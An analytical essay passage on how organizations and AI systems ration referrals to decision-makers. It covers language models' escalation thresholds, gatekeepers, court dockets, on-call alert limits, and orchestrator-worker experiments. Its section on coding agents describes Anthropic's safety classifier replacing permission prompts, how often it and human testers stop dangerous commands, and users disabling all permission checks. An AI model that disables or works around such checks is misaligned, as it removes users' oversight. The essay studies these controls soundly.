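A toll works only if those who refer cases take account of it. An operator can impose a toll on an AI agent's referrals without charging money, by stating the costs of an error and a referral in its instructions. In Shaikh's formula, the toll would be part of γ. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether language models use such information, after first measuring what the models do without it.

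Eight models from four families predicted human decisions taken from real records: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Most prompts included a statistic, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. After making a prediction, the model had to either act on it or escalate to a human.

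All the models escalated less when the statistic implied a more accurate prediction, but they differed greatly in how often they escalated. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a line to each model's choices to find the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The last column below is our own calculation of how much worse an error would have to be than an escalation for that threshold to be optimal.

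| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Cost of an error, relative to an escalation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A low figure means the model acts even when it is quite likely to be wrong. A figure over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if its predictions were always right. None of these thresholds is a mistake in itself, since the prompts didn't say how to weigh errors against referrals. But an operator who replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano, from the same company, might receive far more referrals. Larger models did not consistently escalate more or less than smaller ones, so operators would have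 to measure each new model's threshold.

The researchers also left out the statistic and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation rate. The inferred estimate was too high in 66% of the combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's was 80% overall, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but it was up to 38 points too low on some loan cases and up to 27 points too high on some comments. This measure is indirect, since a model might escalate for reasons other than a low estimate of its accuracy.

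DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as an escalation, which makes 75% the right threshold. They also let the models reason for longer. The figures are the shares of cases in which the model made the cheaper choice.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
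| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs in the prompt hardly affected Qwen3.5-9B unless it could also reason. GPT-5-mini did some reasoning in every condition, which may be why stating the costs was enough to help it. Even in the best condition, the models made the more expensive choice in 13% to 21% of cases, so an operator could not rely on stated costs to keep referrals at a chosen level.

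The researchers got much better results by training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the statistic, multiplying the chance of error by the penalty for an error, and comparing the result with the penalty for escalating. The trained model chose the option with the lower expected penalty almost every time. This held when the penalty for an error was from 2 to 50 times the penalty for escalating, and for the film predictions, which were not in its training data.

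But this success depended on the statistic. Without it, the trained model still did the calculation correctly but used an invented accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. It made the lower-penalty choice in about 84% of cases overall, but in only 48% to 68% when an error carried four times the penalty of an escalation. The training had taught it to apply the decision rule but not to estimate how likely it was to be right. An operator would therefore need to measure the model's accuracy on past decisions of each kind and give it that figure.

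## How organizations ration access to decision-makers

Workers who misjudge their chances of being right will refer the wrong cases, however easy or hard it is to ask. Many organizations therefore don't leave the choice of what to refer entirely to workers. Some appoint a person to screen referrals, some let the decision-maker pick a few of the referred cases, and some let workers decide cases below a set limit without asking.

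Any of these devices can block a referral that the decision-maker needed to see, or pass one that someone lower down could have settled. The share of referrals that gets through doesn't show how often either happens. Suppose 20 referrals in 100 need a manager. One gatekeeper might pass exactly those 20, while another who picks 20 at random will on average pass four of them, along with 16 that don't need the manager, and block the other 16 that do. Organizations usually know what share of referrals they let through, but seldom how many of these errors they make. Wrongly blocked referrals are especially hard to count because nobody looks at them again.

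### Gatekeepers and their incentives

Many gatekeepers, such as family doctors, settle cases as well as sort them. Shumsky and Pinker (2003), in *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services*, model a gatekeeper who makes an initial diagnosis, then tries to solve the customer's problem or refers it to a specialist. The more complex the problem, the less likely the gatekeeper is to solve it. Shumsky and Pinker work out the referral rate that is best for the firm and propose pay schemes that lead gatekeepers to adopt it.

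An invented example shows why payment is difficult. An attempt by the gatekeeper costs €10, and a specialist costs €60 per case. If the attempt fails, the firm loses €40 in goodwill and still needs the specialist, so a failure costs €100 on top of the attempt. Trying is therefore cheaper than referring only if the chance of success is above 50%. Suppose the chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across cases.

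| What the gatekeeper does | Cases referred immediately | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts every case | 0% | €60 |
| Refers every case | 100% | €60 |
| Refers half the cases at random | 50% | €60 |
| Refers the half least likely to succeed | 50% | €47.50 |

A bonus for referring 50% of cases would reward the last two gatekeepers equally, although one of them saves the firm nothing. The right rate also depends on the gatekeeper's skill, which the gatekeeper usually knows better than the firm. Other simple schemes lead gatekeepers to refer too many cases or too few. Paying them for each customer seen encourages them to refer any case that would take a long time, while fining them for each referral encourages them to attempt cases that will probably fail.

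### How midwives' referrals changed with workload

In Shumsky and Pinker's model, customers arrive at regular intervals. Later models allow for random arrivals but still assume that gatekeepers refer at the same rate however busy they are. Freeman, Savva and Scholtes (2016), in *Gatekeepers at Work*, tested this assumption with five years of records from the delivery unit of a large UK teaching hospital. The gatekeepers were midwives, who look after the mother during labour and deliver the baby if all goes well. Otherwise, they refer her to a physician, who uses forceps or a vacuum pump or performs an emergency caesarean. The staff earn fixed salaries, so their pay doesn't depend on whether they refer.

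The unit handled 23,300 births between April 2008 and March 2013. The researchers left out planned caesareans, very high-risk births, and mothers transferred from a neighbouring midwife-led unit because they already needed a specialist. Physicians delivered 38% of the remaining 16,355 births. For each birth, the researchers calculated the number of other patients per midwife during the preceding three hours, which averaged 1.11. They counted a labour as complex if the hospital had induced it with drugs, because induced labour is more painful and harder to manage.

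The table compares the estimated rates in quiet periods (0.39 other patients per midwife) and busy periods (1.90). These workloads are two standard deviations below and above the average.

| Type of labour | Outcome | Quiet | Busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induced | Physician-led delivery | 37.1% | 42.3% |
| Spontaneous | Physician-led delivery | 39.6% | 35.8% |
| Spontaneous | Epidural | 32.0% | 22.8% |

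Workload had no detectable effect on midwives' referrals overall, because the rates for the two groups moved in opposite directions. A hospital manager who tracked only the total would have missed both changes.

An epidural is an injection into the lower back that blocks labour pain. It requires an anaesthetist, and the midwife must then stay with the mother for at least half an hour, so a midwife with two patients has a reason to offer fewer epidurals. Epidurals also make a physician more likely to have to intervene. Freeman and colleagues conclude that the drop in epidurals explains the whole fall in referrals after spontaneous labour. However, they estimate that an epidural raises the chance of a physician-led delivery by 19 percentage points. At that rate, the nine-point fall in epidurals would reduce referrals by less than two points, about half of the fall in the table.

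The study can't determine which referrals were needed. If 37.1% is the right rate for induced labour, about one in eight referrals in busy periods was needless. If 42.3% is right, about five in every 100 mothers in quiet periods needed a physician and did not get one. The paper suggests that patients may receive too much treatment at both extremes, with needless referrals when midwives are busy and needless epidurals when they are not, though a mother in severe pain might not consider her epidural needless.

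The evidence is stronger for epidurals than for referrals. If workload had no effect, a fall in epidurals as large as the one observed would occur by chance less than 1 time in 1,000, and a rise in referrals after induced labour as large as the one observed would occur about 1 time in 40. Another possible explanation is that busy midwives gave worse care, which made more interventions necessary. Freeman and colleagues reject this because babies' health scores did not fall and mothers did not stay longer in hospital. But tears during delivery became more common at busy times, so they have not fully ruled it out.

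Hiring more gatekeepers does not necessarily reduce referrals. The researchers estimated the effect of always having ten midwives on duty instead of eight, which would cost about £678,200 more a year. The share of mothers with a midwife to themselves would rise from 74% to 95%. Physician-led deliveries would fall by 2.1% among induced mothers but rise by 1.9% among the others, who would also receive 6.1% more epidurals. Across the unit, referrals would rise slightly.

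A shortage at the next level has the opposite effect. When another patient was in the operating theatre, an induced mother was about ten percentage points less likely to have a physician-led delivery. Freeman and colleagues also cite two studies of intensive care. Kim and colleagues found that emergency patients were less likely to get a bed when the unit was fuller, and KC and Terwiesch found that full units were more likely to discharge patients early. Patients who were denied a bed or discharged early were more likely to need readmission later, so some of the load that the unit had turned away came back.

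### The Supreme Court's choice of cases

A decision-maker with enough authority can refuse most referrals. The US Supreme Court has been able to choose most of its cases since the Judiciary Act of 1925, which Congress passed after the justices complained of a growing backlog. The losing side in a lower court petitions for a writ of certiorari, an order that brings the case up for review. The Court takes the case if four of the nine justices vote to hear it. This "rule of four", which is a custom and not part of the Act, protects against wrongly turning a case away because a minority can bring it before the whole Court.

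The justices' clerks, who are usually recent law graduates serving for a year, do most of the reading. Since the early 1970s, most justices have pooled their clerks for this work. Each petition goes to one clerk, who summarises it in a memo and recommends whether to grant it. All the justices in the pool receive the same memo.

The Harvard Law Review counts the results of petitions to the U.S. Supreme Court every year. *The Statistics* (2025) covers the term that began in October 2024. People who cannot afford the Court's fees may file without paying them, and the Court lists those petitions separately.

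| Petitions | Considered | Granted | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee paid | 1,369 | 64 | 4.7% |
| Fee waived | 2,652 | 4 | 0.2% |
| Total | 4,021 | 68 | 1.7% |

The Court also decided 66 cases summarily, without a full hearing. About 97% of petitions ended in denial, dismissal or withdrawal.

According to SCOTUSblog's *Petitions*, the justices usually decide on petitions at about two dozen private conferences a term. That is nearly 170 petitions per conference, so discussing each for one minute would take almost three hours. The justices discuss only the petitions that at least one of them has asked to discuss, and deny the rest.

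The number of cases the Court hears depends much more on the justices' time than on the number of petitions. SCOTUSblog describes a typical term as having over 8,000 petitions and between 50 and 70 grants. That description fits earlier terms better than this one. With 60 grants, a petitioner's chance in such a term would be about 0.75%, less than half the recent rate. Such a docket protects the decision-maker from overload almost perfectly, but a petition must meet a higher standard when competition is stronger.

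Controlling the number of cases does not spread the work evenly over time. The justices heard arguments in 58 cases in the following term, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court set to release 35 rulings by July* (2026). At the start of May, with about two months left, they still had to rule on 35 of them.

#### Errors in choosing cases

At least some needless grants are visible, because the Court sometimes accepts a case, finds it unsuitable and dismisses it as "improvidently granted". In the 2024 term, it did this in at least three of the 65 accepted cases it disposed of, or about 5%. It reversed or vacated the lower court's judgment in 44 of the 59 cases it decided on the merits after granting certiorari, not counting brief orders. This suggests that the justices tend to choose cases where they suspect a mistake.

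There is no comparable count of petitions the Court should have granted. If 1% of the 3,890 unsuccessful petitions deserved a hearing, that would be 39 cases, more than half the number the Court granted. A denial doesn't settle the legal question, so someone else can raise it in a later petition, though that may be too late for the first petitioner.

The Court grants unpaid petitions far less often than paid ones, but this difference doesn't show how many good petitions it missed. Prisoners file many of the unpaid petitions without a lawyer's help. The Court may reject more of these because they less often raise a question that matters to other courts, or because the petitioners lacked the training to present a good question well.

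The success rate also varies with the kind of dispute. In U.S. Courts' *Table B-2* (2025), 26 of 107 petitions about decisions by government agencies succeeded (24%), compared with 20 of 939 in criminal cases (2%). The table covers only petitions from the federal appeals courts, over a different twelve months from Harvard's figures, and the two counts of grants are not comparable.

Critics of the clerks' pool argue that it gives too much influence to one inexperienced lawyer. For a rough calculation of the risk, suppose each clerk overlooks one worthy petition in five, independently of the other clerks. If all nine justices' offices read every petition separately, the chance that they all overlook a worthy one is negligible. If seven offices share a memo and two read separately, there are three readings and the chance is 0.8%. If all nine share one memo, the chance is 20%. A pool of seven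 therefore saves two-thirds of the reading for a small increase in risk, provided that offices outside the pool still read the petitions themselves. However, clerks with similar training probably make similar mistakes, so extra readings reduce the risk by less than this calculation implies.

Justice John Paul Stevens, who kept his clerks out of the pool, thought the pool also made clerks too cautious. A clerk who wrongly recommends granting review can be embarrassed in front of several justices, but probably nobody will find out if a clerk wrongly recommends denying it. This resembles the gatekeeper's problem with pay, since the clerk has more to lose from one kind of error than from the other.

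### Limits on alerts

Engineers who keep large computer services running take turns on call, and monitoring programs page them when something seems wrong. Adding an alert takes little effort, so alerts accumulate. One reader told Google about engineers who received about a hundred pages in a 24-hour shift and ignored many of them. The pages about real problems were hard to spot among the rest.

Google's *Being On-Call* sets a limit of two incidents per 12-hour shift for the company's site reliability engineers, who look after its most important services. All alerts with the same underlying cause count as one incident. Engineers need six hours on average to find the cause, repair the damage, write a report and fix the bugs, so two incidents fill a shift.

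Two incidents take up a team's full capacity for a shift, a utilisation of 1 in queueing terms, so a team that averaged two would already be overloaded. Google therefore expects most shifts to have no incidents. If incidents arrive at random and at least half of shifts have none, the average is at most about 0.7 per shift, and at most about 3% of shifts have three or more, compared with 32% at an average of two.

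The limit is also meant to protect the work that prevents later incidents. In Google's *On-Call Rotations with Andrew Widdowson (APW)*, Widdowson, a long-serving reliability engineer, describes how engineers who are paged again before they can write up the last failure never do so, which leaves its cause in place and may lead to another page. Google judges the load over more than a day, because a single bad day doesn't call for drastic action.

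#### Who applies the limit

Teams apply the limit mainly by controlling which alerts can page someone. According to Google's *On-Call*, anyone on a team may propose a new alert, but the whole team reviews it. The alert must require immediate action that the system can't take itself. The team then tests it for about a week, perhaps by emailing its author instead of paging anyone, and approves or rejects it based on how much of the limit its pages would have used.

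Suppose a team averages 0.5 incidents per shift, and a proposed alert would have fired on four unrelated occasions in 14 test shifts. Approving the alert would raise the average to about 0.8 and the share of shifts with three or more incidents from 1.4% to nearly 5%. The team can then judge whether detecting those failures is worth the extra load.

The third incident of a shift still reaches the engineer, because a service that fails at 3 a.m. needs someone to repair it. Exceeding the limit instead triggers measures to reduce future incidents. Google recommends tracking the average number of incidents over the previous 21 days and warning managers when it passes an agreed level. If a team stays over the limit, its managers put specific load-reduction targets in the quarterly plan, and another team may lend it an experienced engineer. In extreme cases, the reliability engineers can "give back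 the pager", leaving the software's developers to answer its alerts until it improves.

This last measure puts the burden on the people who can remove its cause, so it works less well when the cause lies elsewhere. Google describes an imaginary team that regularly receives five incidents per 12-hour shift, which amount to 30 hours of work. Many of its alerts come from congestion in a network that another team runs, so its engineers can only refer the problem to that team. For the problems it can control, the team records the cause of every outage, finds that manual changes often introduce faults, and prioritizes automating those changes.

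Google calculates that a permanent fix that takes 120 hours has saved as much time as it took once it prevents 30 pages that would each take four hours to handle. For a fault that pages someone twice a week, that takes 15 weeks.

The two errors are hard to measure here as well. An alert that the team rejects might have caught a failure early, while too many trivial alerts can make an engineer overlook a serious one. Google also warns that when the load is very low, engineers seldom deal with failures and lose touch with the system, so it wants each of them to be on call at least once or twice a quarter. These documents explain Google's reasoning and experience but don't compare failures in teams with and without the limit. Smaller companies would find some of the measures hard to copy, because a team with one site and two people always on call needs at least eight engineers to keep each person's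 on-call time to 25% or less.

### Authority limits

An organization can also let workers settle any case below a certain size without asking. Suppose a firm places 1,000 orders a month, of which 800 are for €100, 150 for €1,000 and 50 for €10,000. If only orders over €5,000 need approval, the manager checks 5% of the orders, which make up 68% of the spending. Lowering the limit to €500 quadruples the number of orders the manager has to check and raises the share of spending covered to 89%.

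Such a limit makes sense when the size of a case is a good guide to how much harm a mistake could do. But a €100 order for the wrong safety valve might do more damage than a €10,000 order for too many chairs. Inflation also tightens limits set in money, so a firm that leaves them unchanged for years will refer more and more ordinary purchases.

Evernote, which makes a note-taking application, set a limit by risk instead of money when it moved its service to Google's data centres. Google's account includes the company's description of the scheme. The engineer on call is paged only for problems that need immediate action and threaten the agreed level of service, and then rates the incident from 1 to 3. Incidents that count as severity 1 under a written list of criteria go to a manager and a special team. The engineer handles the others alone from start to finish.

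Because the engineer applies the limit, rating a serious incident too low can keep it from the people who should see it. Evernote reduces this risk with written criteria and a review of incidents every morning, when colleagues can notice a wrong rating. The harm from a wrong rating then depends on how much damage the incident can do before the next review. Evernote doesn't give the share of incidents in each category, so neither error can be estimated from its description.

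Google's error budgets set a limit on accumulated harm. A service that promises to be available 99.99% of the time may be down for about 13 minutes a quarter. Developers and reliability engineers agree in advance on a share of this time. Releases continue as usual while total downtime stays below that share, but if downtime exceeds it, the teams can halt new features until the service is stable. If the share were half, two three-minute outages would not affect releases, but a third would bring the total to nine minutes and could stop them.

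An accumulated limit is harder to evade than a limit on each case, because two short outages use as much of the budget as one outage of the same total length. However, the budget registers harm only after it has happened, so it suits mistakes that people can reverse within minutes and would be a poor way to control unrecoverable payments. It may also halt a safe release because earlier ones were faulty.

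Sometimes an organization raises the limit on a worker's authority for the length of a job. According to Widdowson, a Google engineer on call has "temporary equivalent authority to a vice president". The engineer may not know the failing service best, but is present and knows the current state of the incident. In Galbraith's hierarchy, a decision goes up to someone with a wider view. In an outage, waiting for that person may do more harm than the engineer's narrower view, and the engineer can still ask for help.

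### Permission prompts in coding agents

Coding agents are AI agents that write and run software. They can delete files or send data to the wrong place, so their developers have often made them ask the user before acting. Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. When an agent's authority limit is set this close to zero, almost every decision goes to the user, whose attention becomes scarce.

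Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users could avoid the prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do, but they had to configure the sandbox for each new capability. They could also turn off all permission checks, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations. According to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study, new users let the agent act without any prompts in about 20% of sessions, and users grant it more autonomy as they gain experience.

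In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97% of prompts. The newsletter Resilient Cyber quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. A careful user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless and useful, so neither figure proves that users were careless.

In a more informative test, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, according to Hyrax, a company blog that summarises Anthropic's results. A classifier, a program that judges whether an action is safe, stopped 937, or 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

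The decline suggests fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason for the testers' low score, because they let through about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. They may not have recognised the danger, in which case fewer prompts would help only a little.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 commands are dangerous, and that a user who is asked to approve each command performs as the testers did. If the user refuses 3% of all prompts, that is 30 commands, of which only one or two are dangerous. The other 28 or 29 are harmless, though the user may have good reasons to refuse some of them. The user still lets through eight or nine dangerous commands, while a classifier with the reported success rate would let through about one.

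Anthropic's auto mode puts a classifier of this kind between the agent and the user. The mode became the default in August 2026 for individual subscribers and small teams, while large companies and customers who build their own products on Claude still had to opt in. The classifier acts as a gatekeeper and handles nearly every decision without the user. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

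Whether this is an improvement also depends on how many harmless actions the classifier blocks, which the 89% figure doesn't measure. If it wrongly blocked 1% of them, the agent in the example would have to find another way to do about ten things in every 1,000. At 10%, the agent would be blocked about 100 times, and users would soon be answering prompts again.

All of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product that replaced the prompts. Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Those customers chose to use it, so they may already have been more productive or had work that suited it better.

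Hyrax reports another difference in Anthropic's data: users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work. People may read plans more carefully because plans come up less often and are easier to understand than single commands. Or they may disagree more often about how to do a job than about whether to run a command. If the first explanation is right, users' attention is better used on a few plans than on hundreds of commands. But approving a plan cannot prevent harm from a command the plan didn't mention, so something else must check the commands.

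### Costs and failures of each device

Each device saves the decision-maker's time at someone else's expense.

| Device | What it costs | Whom it silences | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | The gatekeeper's time, plus failed attempts at cases that needed a specialist | People whose problem looks simpler than it is | The gatekeeper is too busy to judge cases carefully, or gains from one kind of error |
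| Discretionary docket | Hours spent reading petitions, nearly all of which the Court refuses | Petitioners who cannot present their case well | Good cases outnumber the places, or all the readers make the same mistake |
| Alert budget | Engineers' time for testing alerts and repairing causes | People who propose alerts for rare or slowly growing faults | Another team controls the cause, or managers tolerate a load above the limit |
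| Authority limit | Mistakes in cases below the limit | Colleagues elsewhere whom a small decision affects | Size is a poor guide to harm, or workers split cases to stay below the limit |
| Permission prompt | An interruption for every action | Nobody formally, but users approve actions they would have refused if they had read them | Prompts are frequent, or users cannot recognise a dangerous action |
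| Automatic classifier | Harmless actions that it blocks, and dangerous ones that it allows | Users who would have objected to an action that the classifier allowed | The agent does something harmful that the classifier cannot recognise |

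## What experiments with orchestrator models show

Coding agents refer decisions to a person, but models in a tree of calls refer them to another model. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested POrchestra, a system in which worker models can refer problems to an orchestrator while they work. They cite Galbraith's 1974 article as the inspiration for the system's messages.

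### How a worker asks for a change

The orchestrator starts each worker with a subtask, some background, a set of tools and a budget of steps. In similar earlier systems, these stay fixed until the worker finishes or runs out of steps. A POrchestra worker can pause at any step and ask for a change to any of them. Its instructions suggest asking when it meets an obstacle that it can't overcome alone, such as an unclear task or a missing tool. A request has three parts:

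- Status: what the worker has done so far and what is blocking it.
- Request: the change it wants.
- Evidence: the tool outputs that support the request.

The orchestrator can then change the assignment or stop the worker. If it changes the assignment, the same worker continues with a full record of its earlier steps, whereas a new worker would have only the information the orchestrator passed on.

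In one run, the user wanted to save the lofts in whichever postal code had the lowest property crime rate. The orchestrator already had the rates for 18 postal codes. It told a worker to look up the other 12 and compare all 30, but left the first 18 rates out of the assignment. The worker found that the lowest rate among its 12 was 12.17, and asked for the missing rates before saving anything. One of them was 3.44, so without the request the worker might have saved the wrong lofts. The worker could not complete the subtask as assigned, and only the orchestrator had the missing information.

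### Gains when the task changes

Feng and colleagues ran 128 scenarios from GAIA2, a benchmark that tests agents on simulated applications such as email, calendars and shopping, where new messages can arrive during the task. They also used GAIA, a set of research questions that require web searches and other tools, and 100 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified. The figures below are success rates with Gemini-3-Flash as POrchestra's orchestrator and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the worker.

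| Benchmark | POrchestra | Best other system | AOrchestra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA2 | 55.5% | 44.5% | 43.0% |
| GAIA | 77.6% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 79% | 78% | 71% |

The best of the other systems on GAIA2 was ReAct, a single agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools. AOrchestra is a closer comparison because it also has an orchestrator and workers, but its orchestrator can change course only after a worker returns.

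The 11-point gap on GAIA2 amounts to 14 scenarios. If the two systems' results were independent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 8 times in 100. But POrchestra also beat the best other system by 7 to 8 points with each of two other worker models, so chance is a less likely explanation.

POrchestra beat the best other system by a much smaller margin on GAIA and SWE-bench Verified, where the task mostly stays the same while the agent works. Galbraith's theory would predict this.

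### Three questions about a wine bar

In one GAIA2 scenario, for example, a user wants to meet a client, Deniz Öztürk, at a wine bar on Sunday. The agent must put the meeting in the calendar and email her that the reservation is confirmed. If she replies within three minutes that she is coming, the agent must also book a cab and message the people who attended a staff training session the day before. Otherwise, it should do nothing more.

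The orchestrator first assigned only the calendar entry, the email and a report to the user. The worker did these and then asked three questions.

1. An email arrived from someone called Nalani Jensen, and the worker asked whether it mattered. The orchestrator told it to check, and to keep watching for a reply from Deniz. It also gave the worker the tools for the cab and the group message. Nalani had written only that she would be there on Sunday.
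2. An email arrived from Aurelia, and the worker asked again. The orchestrator told it to find out whether Deniz, or someone on her behalf, had confirmed. Aurelia's email did not settle this.
3. An email arrived from Deniz, but the worker thought that the three minutes were over. It asked whether to read the email or stop. The orchestrator noted the time of arrival and told it to read the email and go ahead if Deniz had confirmed.

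Deniz had confirmed, so the worker booked the cab and sent the message. The benchmark's checker accepted the result. AOrchestra failed the same scenario. Its first worker waited 180 seconds and concluded that no confirmation had come, and a second worker checked the inbox and reached the same conclusion.

POrchestra's worker asked partly because its instructions for GAIA2 tell it to report any new notification before doing anything else that has an effect outside the system. This rule resembles an authority limit set close to zero for one kind of event. Two of the three questions concerned emails that turned out not to matter. That adds little work with one worker and a quiet inbox, but the same rule could produce many needless referrals with a busy inbox.

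### How soon workers ask

Suppose a worker has 30 steps, POrchestra's default budget on GAIA2, and something goes wrong at a random moment. If the orchestrator can intervene only at the end, the worker loses 15 steps on average. Feng and colleagues prove more generally that when a worker runs for H steps and the problem must be fixed within δ steps, the chance that help arrives in time is δ/H. If the problem in the 30-step example must be fixed within three steps, the chance is 10%.

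An orchestrator could instead check on its workers at regular intervals, which programmers call polling. By the same reasoning, checking every five steps would reduce the average delay to about 2.5 steps, but it would interrupt workers that have no problem.

To compare these approaches, Feng and colleagues took away a worker's access to a tool at a random moment. When workers could ask for help, they recovered in 92% of cases, with an average delay of 1.67 steps. More frequent polling also improved recovery and shortened the delay, but cost more. On ordinary GAIA2 tasks, frequent polling helped in scenarios where the requirements changed but could lower success overall by breaking up the work. Calling the orchestrator only when a worker finished or hit an error missed problems that produced no error message.

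A worker notices a missing tool as soon as it tries to use it, but may take much longer to recognise that its approach is failing. In a GAIA question about the population of Greenland, a worker needed the estimate for 2020 that Wikipedia showed on 1 January 2021. Its second search returned a figure for the wrong year, and it made 24 more attempts with the same two tools before it asked for access to old versions of the page. The orchestrator then let it run code that could retrieve them, and the worker found the answer in one step. The average of 1.67 steps is therefore probably too low for problems that emerge gradually.

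The revoked-tool test also can't measure how often workers fail to notice a badly specified subtask, because the tool failure alerts them.

### What the orchestrator needs from a request

Feng and colleagues removed the status, the request or the evidence from the messages, one at a time. Success on GAIA2 fell each time, and it fell most without the evidence, probably because an orchestrator needs the tool outputs to check whether the worker has understood the problem. A human manager has the same difficulty when a worker leaves something out of a referral, but can usually go and find the missing information.

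The finding makes short referrals less attractive. A worker can state its request in a sentence, but the supporting outputs may run to pages, so the part most useful to the parent may also take up most of its context window.

The researchers also tested which kinds of changes the orchestrator needs to be able to make. They disabled one kind at a time.

| Change that the orchestrator could no longer make | Fall in success on GAIA2 |
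|---|---|
| A different or larger subtask | 10.2 points |
| More background | 7.8 points |
| Other tools | 7.1 points |
| More steps | 6.3 points |

The order is uncertain, since the first and last rows differ by only about five scenarios. But each kind of change seems to help. In the wine-bar scenario, for example, the worker needed a larger task and more tools, so an orchestrator that could only grant more steps would not have helped.

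### What asking costs

The table gives the average cost per task in US cents, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the worker. The communication cost covers writing requests and dealing with them. Feng and colleagues had to estimate it for GAIA.

| | GAIA, AOrchestra | GAIA, POrchestra | GAIA2, AOrchestra | GAIA2, POrchestra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine orchestration | 3.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Communication | None | 2.7 | None | 0.9 |
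| Workers | 5.5 | 3.0 | 14.0 | 7.8 |
| Total | 8.8 | 7.8 | 16.9 | 10.1 |

Communication made up about 35% of POrchestra's total cost on GAIA and 9% on GAIA2. The savings covered this cost on both benchmarks because workers wasted fewer steps on assignments that could not succeed.

On GAIA, the system spent 4.8 cents on orchestration and communication together, compared with 3.3 cents for AOrchestra's orchestration. It therefore saved money by doing more coordination and less other work. This works well when the orchestrator has time to spare, but it would work less well if many workers shared a busy orchestrator, because the cost in cents doesn't include the delay to the other workers.

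### Learning from requests

An orchestrator can also learn from a request how to write better assignments. Feng and colleagues use these requests to train a small orchestrator, Qwen3.5-9B. After each request, a model judges whether an earlier decision by the orchestrator caused the problem. A user's change of mind doesn't count, because the orchestrator could not have foreseen it. In the crime-rate example, the model judged that the orchestrator had caused the problem and wrote a hint to include the rates already collected.

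The training program then gives a copy of the model the orchestrator's original situation along with the hint. It adjusts the small orchestrator to make the same choices as the copy. The program also rewards decisions from runs that succeeded.

After basic training on examples, the small orchestrator succeeded in 43.8% of GAIA2 scenarios. Training on successful runs without the hints raised this to 46.1%, and the full method raised it to 49.2%. The hints therefore account for about four scenarios in 128, which is encouraging but weak evidence. The experiment did not measure the number of requests, so the trained orchestrator may have improved by writing assignments that needed fewer objections or by answering objections better.

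An orchestrator's answers can also be wrong. In one training run, a worker asked for help finding a website, and the orchestrator suggested an address without checking it. The worker searched the site and found only an essay-writing service, and the task eventually ran out of time.

### One worker at a time

POrchestra has only one active worker at a time, although a run on GAIA or GAIA2 can create up to ten. A worker that asks a question stops until it gets an answer, so the orchestrator never has more than one request waiting. The experiments therefore did not test overload.

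Feng and colleagues say they chose this design because systems whose workers took turns had done better than one whose workers ran in parallel. Their own results are mixed, since Orchestra-o1, which can run workers in parallel, beat AOrchestra on GAIA2 with two of the three worker models. The researchers accept that parallel work could save time on independent subtasks, and leave coordinating simultaneous requests to later research.

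### More workers and more messages

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested orchestrators that receive reports from several workers. They first published the study in December 2025 and have since extended it to 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. The models are from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the most capable of them are GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

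Teams in the main experiments usually had three workers. In the centralized structure, an orchestrator gave them subtasks and collected their findings for up to five rounds. A turn is one step of reasoning and response by any agent.

| Structure | Who communicates | Turns per task | Extra turns | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | 7.2 | None | 46.6% |
| Independent | Nobody, and a program joins the answers together | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
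| Decentralized | Workers with one another | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Centralized | Workers with the orchestrator | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | Workers with the orchestrator and one another | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

On average, an orchestrator nearly quadrupled the number of turns without improving the result, but the effect varied widely between tasks. On questions about company finances, the centralized structure raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%, because one worker could read regulatory news while others studied company filings and operations. On crafting tasks in the game Minecraft, it lowered success from 56.8% to 28.2%. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns. The orchestrator split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among different workers, although each step depended on the one before. These results support the view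 that factored cognition relies on nearly independent parts.

In a smaller test, newer models benefited more from the centralized structure. On a web-browsing benchmark, it beat a single agent by 3 percentage points with GPT-5.2, 8 with Gemini 3 Pro and 14 with Gemini 3 Flash, whereas it had made almost no difference with the older models.

#### Whether extra messages stop helping

Kim and colleagues also report that success levels off as agents send more messages. They fit the curve success = 0.73 + 0.28 × ln(c), where c is the number of messages per turn, and put the plateau at about c = 0.39.

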